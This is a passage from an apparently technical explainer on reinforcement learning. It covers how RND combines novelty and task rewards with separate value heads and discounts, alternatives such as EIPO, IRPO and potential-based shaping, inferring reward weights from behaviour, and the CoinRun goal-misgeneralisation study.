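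The theorem has four assumptions about how preferences combine. First, each objective's preferences and the combined preferences obey the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. Second, all these preferences are *dynamically consistent*, which means that an agent's preferences today about tomorrow match the ones it will have tomorrow. Third, if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preference is too. Fourth, the method of combining must work for any set of objectives, and every objective must affect the result. Pitis also assumes that preferences do not depend on history and that there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

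The core of the proof is short. The expected-utility and indifference assumptions imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the combined value is a weighted sum with fixed weights, w_E V_E + w_I V_I, plus a constant. Dynamic consistency implies that the combined value has a discount factor of its own, γ. Compare two ways of continuing after the same first action, and write ΔV_E and ΔV_I for the differences between their values at the next state. Seen from one step earlier, the difference in combined value can be computed in two ways, which must agree:

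w_E γ_E ΔV_E + w_I γ_I ΔV_I = γ( w_E ΔV_E + w_I ΔV_I ).

If the two continuations earn the same novelty but different scores, then ΔV_I = 0 and the equation gives γ = γ_E. If they earn the same score but different novelty, it gives γ = γ_I. Both can hold only if γ_E = γ_I, in which case Pitis notes that a Markovian combination is possible.

The theorem applies to constant discount factors, such as 0.999 and 0.99. Pitis's framework also lets the discount vary by state and action, so it covers tasks with and without episodes. In this framework, the score's discount factor falls to zero at game over, while novelty's does not. RND would therefore still have two discount functions if γ_E equaled γ_I, as long as its two returns treat game over differently.

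The result means that an RND agent's preferences cannot, in general, be summarised as maximising a fixed weighted sum of score and novelty with a single discount. The actor in the corridor is not dynamically consistent, because its preference at the fork differs from its preference at the entrance.

The theorem applies only to methods of combining rewards that must work for all objectives, so one reward and one discount may be enough to describe the policy in a particular game where score and novelty never conflict. The theorem also does not rule out constructing a reward that makes a given policy optimal, such as a reward of 1 for every action the policy would take. That reward would describe the agent's behaviour, but it would not be a combination of the two rewards. RND's bonus is non-Markovian because it depends on the observations the predictor has already been trained on, so Pitis's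 assumptions fit RND only if the predictor is held fixed.

### Letting the weights change over time

An agent can maximise both discounted returns consistently if it may take time into account. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), Feinberg and Shwartz study the sum of several returns with different discount factors. They show that a *stationary* policy, which ignores elapsed time, may not even come close to the optimum. But when the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is an optimal policy that depends on time at first and becomes stationary after some point.

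Their handbook chapter *Mixed Criteria* shows that adding the time to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a single discount. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, writes out the construction. With 0.999 as the common discount factor, the reward at step t becomes

r_E + (0.99 / 0.999)ᵗ r_I,

where the weights are again included in the rewards. By the time the agent reaches the fork, the factor on novelty is 0.44. The unexplored room is then worth 0.48 and the coin 0.99, so the agent turns left and keeps to its plan.

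Pitis derives the same kind of rule from the axioms by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. This requires storing only one extra number per objective. The axioms don't determine the common discount factor, and Pitis mentions using the highest individual factor but doesn't argue that it is the right choice.

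Consistency would be a poor fit for exploration. The factor on novelty falls to about 0.01 after 500 steps, or roughly half a minute of play, in games that Burda and colleagues allow to run for five minutes. Carmon's review of the theory shows that in a finite problem, after a certain time, every action of an optimal policy must also be optimal for the reward with the slowest discounting, so novelty could then only break ties. An RND agent trained this way would explore near the start of each game and ignore novelty later, although in Montezuma's Revenge the unexplored rooms lie far from the start.

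Pitis also argues against strict consistency over long horizons, because it makes all later behavior depend on the agent's initial preferences. One proposed compromise resets the weights every N steps, and another gradually replaces old weights with new ones. RND corresponds to the extreme case N = 1, where the weights reset at every step. This keeps the agent curious throughout the game, but it also leads to reversals like the one at the fork.

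### Two discounts without value heads

A recent method for training language models also discounts two rewards differently. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted models to reach correct answers with less written reasoning. Their return for a complete response is

R = γᴷ r_correct + r_format,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens (word fragments) and r_format rewards the required layout. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 200 reasoning tokens earns 0.82 and one after 400 earns 0.67, while the formatting reward stays the same. Ayoub and colleagues call the formatting reward "intrinsic", but it has nothing to do with novelty.

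They discounted only the reasoning because discounting the whole response slightly reduced accuracy, as models sometimes left out formatting tags or shortened the answer, for example by dropping zeros from long numbers. When only the reasoning was discounted, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used 22% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and its accuracy stayed at 91%.

The paper describes no value heads. Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO, which in its standard form compares several responses to the same question and uses no learned critic. Both rewards arrive once the response is complete, so the program can discount one, add the other and train on the sum. RND needs separate heads because it has to estimate the part of each return that comes after the rollout ends.

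The formula also avoids the reversal at the fork. K is the number of reasoning tokens from the beginning of the response, including those the model has already written, so the weight on correctness depends on the history. A language model's state is the text so far, which contains that history, so the model needs no extra memory to track the weight.

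## How the weighting of novelty and task reward is set

RND keeps its coefficients fixed throughout training, at 2 for the score and 1 for novelty. The trade-off the actor learns still changes, because the agent rescales both rewards before applying the coefficients and the novelty bonus shrinks as the agent learns.

### What the coefficients multiply

Clipping each reward to at most 1 changes how much each point of the score is weighted. With a coefficient of 2, each point of a 100-point reward has a weight of 0.02, while each point of a 1,000-point reward has a weight of 0.002. Ignoring delays, a policy that gives up one 1,000-point reward for two 100-point rewards does better on the mixture but scores 800 fewer points.

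Normalisation changes the weight of novelty because the agent divides each bonus, a raw prediction error, by a running standard deviation, σ. If σ halves, every raw error counts twice as much.

Finally, the raw error falls as a room becomes familiar. In an invented example, the agent can either enter a room for its novelty or collect a key, which is worth 1 after clipping and therefore 2 in the mixture.

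| Stage of training | Raw bonus | σ | Novelty in the mixture | Key in the mixture | Score : novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, room A is new | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 : 1 |
| Late, room A is familiar | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 : 1 |
| Late, room B is new | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2 | 1 : 2 |

The coefficients are 2 and 1 in every row. Normalisation offsets a general decline in the bonuses, but it cannot restore the bonus for room A relative to room B. It also gives a late discovery a larger bonus than an early one, because σ has fallen by then.

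Rescaling extrinsic rewards can greatly raise or lower an agent's score. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, compared ordinary RND with a version that also divides the extrinsic rewards by a running measure of their spread. On James Bond, PPO without a bonus scored 13,416, RND scored 3,972, and RND with normalised extrinsic rewards scored 13,474. On Gopher, normalisation lowered RND's score from 13,036 to 2,860.

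The actor learns from advantages, so a designer could instead try to control the weights there, by dividing each advantage by its own standard deviation before adding them:

A = 2A_E/σ_E + A_I/σ_I.

The effective weights are then 2/σ_E and 1/σ_I, which change from batch to batch. If σ_I falls from 0.4 to 0.04 during training, the weight on A_I rises from 2.5 to 25, and novelty influences the actor as strongly as before. The method is also risky when rewards are sparse, because in a batch without extrinsic reward, A_E may consist mostly of small critic errors. If their standard deviation is 0.01, the agent multiplies them by 200, and they influence the actor as much as real differences in score would. Normalising the combined advantage avoids this problem because it scales both parts by the same factor.

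### The same coefficient in different tasks

Chen and colleagues also measured the novelty coefficient at which the novelty and task rewards are about the same size. It was 5 in Venture and Time Pilot, 23 in James Bond, 30 in Yars' Revenge and 388 in Enduro. A fixed coefficient therefore gives different mixtures of the two rewards in different games.

Balancing the rewards did not reliably help either. It substantially improved RND on James Bond but made it worse on Yars' Revenge. Although James Bond is considered easy to explore, a large novelty weight worked better there than a very small one. Chen and colleagues found no setting that consistently improved RND across the six games they used for tuning.

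The right weight can also change when only the task's reward changes. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember the path it has found. They added E3B, a bonus for novelty within the current episode, with a coefficient of 0.03 throughout.

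When the task rewarded only success, E3B raised the success rate of an agent with the RetNet memory network from 16% to 56%. When the task also rewarded each step of progress along the path, E3B lowered the same agent's success rate from 75% to 61%. It lowered the success rate similarly with three of the other four memory networks and barely changed it with the fourth. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a dense bonus interferes with a task reward that already teaches the agent what to remember. A second bonus, given only for first visits, interfered much less.

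### Skulls, laser gates and keys

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and call it "dancing with skulls". They suggest that dangerous states are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, so the predictor still makes large errors there. In one episode they plotted, the bonus spiked when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

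The two value heads help explain why the score does not stop this behaviour. When the agent expects no more extrinsic reward, V_E is close to zero, and the extrinsic return after "game over" is also zero. Dying therefore loses no score, and A_E is about zero for careful and reckless actions alike. The weighted sum 2A_E + A_I then reduces to A_I, so the coefficient of 2 has no effect. The intrinsic return continues into the next game, so the agent can still earn novelty reward after dying.

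One possible reason the dancing lasts is that the skull and the explorer can be in many different positions relative to each other, and the predictor needs time to learn them all. Rarity alone does not explain it, since every jump gives the predictor another example to learn from.

The agent tends to open easy doors with keys it needs for the last room for the opposite reason, that the score outweighs novelty. Opening an easy door immediately adds 2 to the mixture. If the last room is 500 steps away, its novelty is discounted to 0.7% of its value at γ_I = 0.99, so it would have to be worth about 300 to match the 2 from the door. V_E does little to correct this, because it estimates the score of the current policy, which hardly ever reaches the last room.

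Burda and colleagues conclude that their novelty bonus is enough for local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not for global exploration, which requires coordinated decisions over a long time. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the novelty coefficient might encourage the agent to save keys, but it would also increase the reward for jumping back and forth over skulls.

### EIPO: novelty without losing score

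Agent57 avoids a fixed weight by letting a bandit choose among policies with different values of β. Chen and colleagues instead adjust the weight while a single mixture policy trains. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), tries to solve

maximise J_mix(π_mix) subject to J_E(π_mix) = max_π J_E(π),

where J_E(π) is the expected discounted score of policy π from the start of an episode, and J_mix(π) is the same quantity for score plus novelty. The constraint requires the mixture policy to score as well as the best possible policy for the task.

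*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) describes the ordinary mixture of novelty and task reward as the solution to a constrained problem, which maximises the score subject to a minimum amount of exploration. EIPO constrains the score instead. If the agent could enforce that constraint exactly, it would use novelty only to choose between policies with equally good scores.

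The agent does not know the best possible score, so EIPO trains a second policy, π_E, on the task reward and uses its score for comparison. A multiplier α, which is not the novelty factor α in Never Give Up, turns the constraint into a penalty:

min over α ≥ 0 of max over π_mix of J_mix(π_mix) + α[ J_E(π_mix) − J_E(π_E) ].

J_mix already counts the extrinsic reward once, so the mixture policy trains on

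(1 + α)r_E + r_I.

The multiplier follows the difference in score between the two policies:

α ← α − η[ J_E(π_mix) − J_E(π_E) ].

If the mixture policy scores less than π_E, α rises and the score gets more weight relative to novelty. If it scores more, α falls. Chen and colleagues start with α = 0.5, which weights score and novelty 1.5 to 1, and use a step size η of 0.005.

EIPO alternates between a stage where the mixture policy collects data, mainly to improve π_E, and a stage where π_E collects data, mainly to improve the mixture policy. It switches when the current stage stops making progress, and it updates α after each stage that improves the mixture policy. Training one policy on the other's data requires the two to be similar, so EIPO uses PPO's clipping to limit how far they move apart in each update.

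EIPO also has two critics, but they differ from RND's. One estimates the score under π_E, which makes it close to an own-greedy head, and the other estimates the whole mixture under π_mix. The signal for improving π_E is

αr_E + γV_mix(s′) − V_mix(s).

When π_E plays a complete episode, all the critic terms except the first cancel, so only the score matters. But the clipped update is applied to single actions in states that the mixture policy visited, so an action that earns no score can receive a positive signal because it leads towards novelty. The policy EIPO uses to measure lost score is therefore partly trained towards novelty, although the other stage trains it on the score alone.

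In a small navigation test, the agent earned 1 point for every step it spent at a goal at the top of a map. Dots appeared in random places in a corridor at the bottom, so the corridor stayed novel. RND kept returning to the dots and did worse than PPO without a bonus. EIPO did best. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

Chen and colleagues then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with at least five seeds each. They report the probability that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game, averaged over games. This probability was 0.49 for RND against PPO without a bonus, so the bonus did not consistently help. It was 0.65 for EIPO against PPO (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67) and 0.59 for EIPO against a version of RND whose novelty weight declines on a fixed schedule. EIPO also outperformed RND on the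 six games with a tuned novelty coefficient, which suggests that changing the weight during training helps. In most games α rose over time, but in Carnival it fell late in training as the score jumped.

| Game | PPO, no bonus | RND | RND, extrinsic reward normalised | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
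| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 47,267 | 66,954 | 48,945 | 48,329 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

EIPO uses normalised extrinsic rewards, so the third column of scores is the fairest comparison. On James Bond, normalisation accounts for most of the improvement over RND, while on Star Gunner nearly all of it comes from EIPO. On Gopher and Kung-Fu Master, EIPO lost most of RND's gain from novelty. The RND scores come from Chen and colleagues' version of the agent, which used a single discount factor of 0.99 and trained for only a fifth as many iterations as the original on Montezuma's Revenge and a tenth as many on most other games.

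Chen and colleagues also argue that EIPO does at least as well as RND in games that are hard to explore. On the 30 games where RND beats PPO, the ratio of EIPO's score to PPO's averaged 436, compared with 385 for RND. But PPO scored only 0.2 on Montezuma's Revenge, so EIPO's ratio on that game is about 12,000, which accounts for nearly all of its mean. The median ratio was lower for EIPO (1.13) than for RND (1.22).

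EIPO needs a second policy, a second critic and extra objectives that keep the two policies from damaging their shared layers. Its settings may also depend on the bonus. With ICM, a bonus based on predicting the next state, the gains were less consistent. EIPO with ICM performed poorly on Enduro because a finite α can make the novelty weight relatively small but never zero, so the method could not completely switch off the effect of novelty.

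### Separate policies for exploring and scoring

Training one policy to explore and another to score avoids having to choose one weighting for both purposes, but the scoring policy still has to learn from what the exploring policy finds. Chen and colleagues tested such an agent, Decoupled-RND, which trains one policy on a mixture of novelty and task reward and the other on task reward alone, and penalises differences between them. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, the hardest game, where ordinary RND scored 2,280, so keeping the policies similar was not enough to preserve RND's benefits there. On Yars' Revenge, it scored 124,984, against 73,411 for RND.

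Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, connect the policies more directly. Their method, IRPO, copies a *base policy* once for each of several intrinsic rewards. Each copy, called an *exploratory policy*, trains on its own intrinsic reward for five updates. IRPO never adds the intrinsic and task rewards together.

Every exploratory policy has two critics. The intrinsic critic guides the policy's five updates, and the extrinsic critic estimates the task reward the policy will collect. Both critics estimate values for the same policy, as RND's heads do, but only the intrinsic critic trains it. The extrinsic critic is used to update the base policy.

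To do this, IRPO calculates how a small change to the *base* policy would have changed the task reward of the *final* exploratory policy. If θ stands for the base parameters and θ̃ for the exploratory parameters after N updates, the chain rule gives

∇_θ J_E(θ̃) = (∂θ̃/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_θ̃ J_E(θ̃).

The first factor traces the effect back through the N exploratory updates. The second is the ordinary policy gradient for the task reward, estimated with the extrinsic critic. IRPO averages these gradients over the exploratory policies, giving more weight to policies with higher task reward.

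The base policy therefore learns to be a good starting point for exploration, but it may not be good at the task itself. Cho and Tran illustrate this with two parameters, where the task is best solved at (0, 0) and the intrinsic reward is highest at (0, −2). With a learning rate of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, each exploratory update moves the policy a tenth of the remaining distance to (0, −2). The best base policy is at about (0, 1.39), because five updates from there end at (0, 0). This is why IRPO's final output is an exploratory policy.

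Cho and Tran compared IRPO with five other methods in nine environments, mostly mazes, with ten seeds each. IRPO reached the highest final performance in seven and tied with one or two other methods for the highest in the other two. DRND, a successor to RND that adds the rewards together, failed completely on a task in which a robot arm has to reach a target. Cho and Tran attribute this to the changing sum of rewards, which makes it hard to tell which actions led to success.

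IRPO needs a lot of data because each update of the base policy uses six batches of experience per intrinsic reward, five for the exploratory updates and one for the final gradient. PPO and other simpler methods learned from fewer samples in several environments, but their performance often leveled off lower. Two exploratory updates were too few to find the reward, and ten used more data without improving the result. IRPO can find an optimal policy only if one is reachable within the chosen number of exploratory updates. Switching to the ordinary task gradient after the first rewards made performance worse.

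The experiments also do not test RND's problem of a fading bonus. IRPO's intrinsic rewards push the agent to spread out through the environment, and Cho and Tran derive them in advance instead of recomputing novelty as the agent learns. They did not run the method on Atari games.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A different remedy changes the bonus so that its weight cannot alter which policy is best. Potential-based bonuses, which reward changes in a potential Φ, have this property. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias, 2024) introduces PBIM, a method that converts other bonuses into this form. PBIM gives the bonus as usual, then subtracts all of it on the last step of the episode, so the total discounted bonus is zero for every policy.

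The later a bonus is deducted, the larger the deduction must be to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a deduction of 2.7 after 100 steps, 152 after 500 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. A variant subtracts the average bonus at each step to keep the final deduction smaller. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the method to GRM, which can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. A delay of 100 steps limits the deduction to 2.7 times the bonus, but with no delay the deduction cancels the bonus immediately and the agent has no reason to explore.

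These methods worked in grid worlds and a cliff-walking task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, where neither PBIM nor GRM outperformed plain RND. PIES, which lowers the weight of the bonus to zero before training ends, didn't outperform RND either. With PIES, the agent may stop exploring before it finds the task reward.

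PPO adds another difficulty. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) avoids PPO for potential-based bonuses because the terms between the first and last steps of a multi-step return cancel. The same happens at each step once the critic has learned the potential. If V is the critic without the bonus, the correct critic with it is V − Φ, and the new temporal-difference error is

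r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

This is the same error as without the bonus, so the actor's advantages do not change. A potential-based bonus can guide such an actor only while the critic's predictions of the bonus are still inaccurate.

The guarantee can also fail when the agent rescales the bonus during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that the classical result applies to a fixed potential, whereas novelty and value estimates change as an agent learns. His survey of twelve families of methods also examines when guarantees still hold under reward normalisation.

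The earlier coin example shows how normalisation can break the guarantee. The potential-based bonus for entering s₁ and the discounted penalty for leaving it were both 0.45. Suppose the agent divides both by a running σ that rises from 1 to 2 between the two steps. The gain remains 0.45, but the discounted loss falls to 0.225. Roaming before taking the coin is now worth 0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125, more than the 1 for taking it immediately. Dividing the potential by the current σ before computing the difference would avoid this, because the gain and the discounted loss would both be 0.225. In practice, σ changes more slowly, so the error at each step would be much smaller.

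A bonus may also become harmless by converging to zero. Caron and colleagues prove that this happens to bonuses based on *information gain*, the reduction in an agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, once the agent is certain enough. Random noise does not prevent this, though it can keep bonuses based on prediction errors from shrinking. However, the agent needs a probabilistic model of its environment to compute information gain, and the bonuses can still draw it away from the task until they fade.

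Forbes and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes a correction that uses separate extrinsic and intrinsic critics. Their method, ADOPS, leaves a bonus alone unless it would change which action is best for the task. For an action that is worse than the best one for the score, the ideal version limits the bonus to just under

V_E*(s) − Q_E*(s, a) + V_I*(s) − γV_I*(s′).

The stars on the extrinsic values mean that later actions are optimal for the task. V_I* is the most novelty an agent can collect while acting that way.

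Suppose staying on the route to a key has an extrinsic value of 0.9 and entering a side corridor has one of 0.6. The novelty value is 0.8 in the current state and 1.0 in the corridor, and γ = 0.99. The bonus for entering the corridor must then stay below 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.99 × 1.0 = 0.11, so ADOPS cuts a bonus of 0.5 to just under 0.11. The corridor's total value is then slightly below the 1.7 for staying on the route, so the agent still earns a bonus for exploring but does better by going for the key. For the action with the highest extrinsic value, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary to keep that action best.

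Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS outperformed RND and all three earlier methods on Montezuma's Revenge. The ideal version of ADOPS requires exact optimal values, while a learning agent has only its critics' estimates. If the extrinsic critic has learned nothing yet and gives every action the same value, ADOPS never reduces a bonus, so exploration can continue. But if the critic has learned the value of the key and not of a larger treasure beyond the corridor, it underestimates the corridor, and ADOPS may then remove the bonus that would have led the agent to the treasure.

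## What the value heads reveal about the policy's goal

Suppose an observer has a trained RND network but not the program that trained it. For any screen, the network outputs action probabilities and two value estimates, V_E and V_I. If the estimates are accurate, the observer knows roughly how much clipped score and how much novelty the agent will collect from there. The observer doesn't know how much weight the actor was trained to give each one, because the coefficients 2 and 1 exist only in the training code.

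The relative sizes of the two value outputs do not show which reward the policy pursues. An agent with V_E = 0.1 for task reward and V_I = 5 for novelty might ignore the score, or it might have trained almost entirely on the score in a game where points are scarce.

Each head also outputs only one number per state, so it does not rank actions. An observer with a copy of the game could rank them by trying each action and adding the reward to the discounted estimate for the next state. Computing the novelty reward would also require the predictor and target networks. The actor never does this calculation.

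### Deleting heads and changing weights

RND's critic only helps train the actor, so deleting V_E from a finished agent, reversing the sign of V_E, or multiplying V_I by 100 would not change the agent's behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a critic as "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent. If training resumed with the altered head, though, the advantages would be wrong and the actor would start to change.

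The same experiment gives a different result in Agent57, which chooses actions directly from Q_E + βQ_I. Deleting Q_I or changing β can change its next action.

There are two ways to change β in Agent57. Changing the policy index j switches the agent to another of its 32 trained policies, with values learned for that policy. Changing only the multiplier β_j in the acting rule gives a new policy, but the networks still output values for the old one.

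MEME would not respond to a new multiplier until its policy head had learned to imitate the new greedy actions.

### Why a new weight gives only one step of improvement

Suppose only the multiplier changes in the earlier coin example. An agent trained with β = 2 roams in both states and never takes the coin. With γ = 0.9, its values are as follows.

| State and action | Q_E | Q_I | Total with β = 2 | Total with β = 0.5 |
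|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s₀, Roam | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| s₁, Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s₁, Roam | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

After an observer lowers β to 0.5, the agent takes the coin in s₀ and earns 1. The old policy would have earned 0.95 under the new weight, so the agent has improved. But the best policy roams first, takes the coin in s₁ and earns 1.4.

The agent misses this plan because its value for roaming in s₀ is still based on roaming again in s₁, whereas with the new weight it would take the coin there. If the networks learned the values of the new policy, roaming in s₀ would have Q_E = 0.9 and Q_I = 1, for a weighted total of 1.4, and the agent would choose it.

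With exact values, the first change can never make the agent worse under the new weight. Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one, and Q the old policy's action value under the new mixture. Since π′ picks the action with the highest Q,

V^π(s) ≤ Q(s, π′(s)) = E[ r + γV^π(s′) ].

The right-hand side describes an agent that follows π′ for one step and π from then on. The same inequality applies at s′, so following π′ for two steps is at least as good as following it for one. Repeating the argument for every later step gives V^π(s) ≤ V^π′(s).

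The proof by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues alternates between choosing the greedy policy and evaluating it. Changing β in a trained agent carries out only the greedy step of one round, and evaluating the resulting policy takes more training. Even the guarantee for the greedy step is only approximate in Agent57, because the networks make errors and the agent adds compressed values.

A critic that received the policy as an input could in principle evaluate the new policy without retraining. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) describes one such design, which runs the actor on learned test states. An encoder then turns the resulting actions and internal activations into a description of the policy for the critic. Agent57's networks, however, receive only the index j, which does not change when an observer edits the multiplier.

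### Recovering the weights from behaviour

An observer might still infer the weights RND gives its two rewards from the actor's choices. This is a simple case of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes as inferring a reward function from demonstrations. Here the observer already knows the two rewards and needs to infer only their weights.

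The calculation is simplest for an actor that has reached the optimum of an objective with an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading out its action probabilities. In each state, such an actor maximises

Σ_a π(a|s) A(s, a) − τ Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where A = w_E A_E + w_I A_I, and τ sets the strength of the entropy bonus. Treat the advantages as fixed and require the probabilities to sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

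log π(a|s) = (w_E/τ) A_E(s, a) + (w_I/τ) A_I(s, a) + c(s),

where c(s) is the same for every action in the state. The observer can therefore regress log action probabilities on the two advantages, with a separate constant for each state. The slopes are w_E/τ and w_I/τ. (If the objective also counted future entropy as reward, the regression would need a third term.)

In an invented example, action a has an A_E that is 0.1 higher than action b's and an A_I that is 0.3 lower, and the actor's log probability for a is 1 lower. Compared with action c, a has an A_E that is 0.2 higher, an A_I that is 0.1 lower and a log probability that is 3 higher. Writing x and y for the two slopes,

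0.1x − 0.3y = −1

0.2x − 0.1y = 3.

The solution is x = 20 and y = 10, so the score has twice the weight of novelty.

Weights of 2 and 1 with τ = 0.1 would produce the same probabilities as weights of 4 and 2 with τ = 0.2, so an observer who doesn't know τ can identify only the ratio of the weights. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) discusses this as a general limit of inverse reinforcement learning, since rescaling a reward does not change how policies rank.

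A second limit arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If A_E and A_I both favour opening a door, the actor will prefer to open it under any positive weights, so an observer learns nothing about the ratio of the weights from that preference. Exact probabilities could show more, because the strength of the preference depends on the weights, but they would not help if the two advantages were proportional to each other in every state the observer saw.

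States where the rewards conflict are more informative. Suppose the actor prefers an action that loses 0.3 in A_E and gains 0.8 in A_I. Then w_E/w_I must be below 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. If in another state it gives up 0.5 in A_I to gain 0.3 in A_E, the ratio must be above 1.67. These bounds need only the actor's preferred actions, so they would also work for a greedy agent such as Agent57.

### Why PPO only approximates this

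RND's objective contains an entropy bonus, but the trained actor may not be at the optimum that the regression assumes. In the formula, the effect on an action's log probability is proportional to the advantage. But because of PPO's clipping, an advantage of 2 may change the action's probability no more in one round than an advantage of 0.2.

RND's entropy weight is also only 0.001. At the optimum, an action whose combined advantage is 0.02 higher than another's would be about 485 million times as likely. The actor would almost never try the worse action, so it would have almost no data to learn that action's exact probability.

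The novelty bonus also fades during training. An actor may still be likely to enter a room because it used to be novel. The current A_I would then be small, so the regression would overestimate the weight on novelty.

Finally, the observer has to estimate both advantages, and errors in those estimates distort the slopes. If the estimates of A_E are much noisier than those of A_I, ordinary regression will tend to understate the weight on the score. Training RND agents with several known ratios would test whether the regression recovers them.

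### A head can predict a reward the policy does not seek

A general value function can accurately predict a signal the agent does not seek, as in Sutton and colleagues' example of predicting how long a game will last. A designer could give RND a third head that predicts the discounted number of blue pixels on future screens, train it the same way as V_E, and leave it out of the actor's update. The head might become very accurate, but the agent would not seek blue pixels.

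The same point applies to the score of the novelty-only agent that Burda and colleagues trained, which collected keys to reach new rooms. A V_E head attached to this agent with zero weight could learn to give higher estimates as the agent approached a key, just as it would in an agent that wanted the points. The two agents would behave differently over a longer period. Burda and colleagues observed that the novelty-only agent had no incentive to keep interacting with objects once the interactions became repetitive, so its score was not consistently high.

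Some agents already have a value head whose estimates aren't used to choose actions or compute advantages. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO that can use separate networks for its actor and critic. PPG adds an extra value head to the actor's network and trains it to predict returns, which helps the network learn useful features. During this training, a penalty keeps the action probabilities close to their previous values.

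Such a head can still affect later behaviour through the features it shares with the actor. Garcin and colleagues found that a critic could influence the actor even when the two networks were separate. When they gave the critic an extra learning objective, the policy tended to collect data with more information relevant to that objective. A critic therefore helps shape the policy during training, although it has no effect on a finished actor.

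The actor and critic may also need different information. In an example by Garcin and colleagues, an agent on an assembly line accepts or rejects parts. To act well, it only needs to know whether the current part is defective. The value under the best policy depends on how many parts are left, so a critic could predict it without information about the current part. An actor that received only the critic's compressed information could not do the task.

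Garcin and colleagues found a similar division in agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. A separate critic network carried 35% more information than a shared network about which level the agent was in. A separate actor network carried 20% less of this information than the shared network, but 23% more about which action led from one observation to the next.

### The CoinRun study

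Langosco and colleagues compared an actor and its critic directly. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Each agent had one value head and no novelty bonus, and its actor and critic shared a convolutional network.

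After the agents had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agents kept their skills in the new setting but used them for a different goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

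A test of what the critic had learned compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In training, the wall at the end of the level predicted the reward as well as the coin did, so the critic could estimate the reward without using the coin.

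Langosco and colleagues also computed which pixels most influenced the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat these maps cautiously because the direction of a pixel's influence was often hard to interpret and the coin might still have mattered somewhat. The comparison of images is better evidence because it measures the coin's effect on the estimate.

Finally, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent passed through. The actor kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, whereas an agent that tried to reach states with high estimates would have stopped there or come back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

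The 114 cases are arrivals at a wall, not separately trained agents, so they show how consistent the behaviour was rather than how often training produces it. The space beyond the wall was also new to both the actor and the critic. The result shows that the two extrapolated differently from the same training. It does not show that they conflict on ordinary levels, where moving right and reaching the wall are equivalent.

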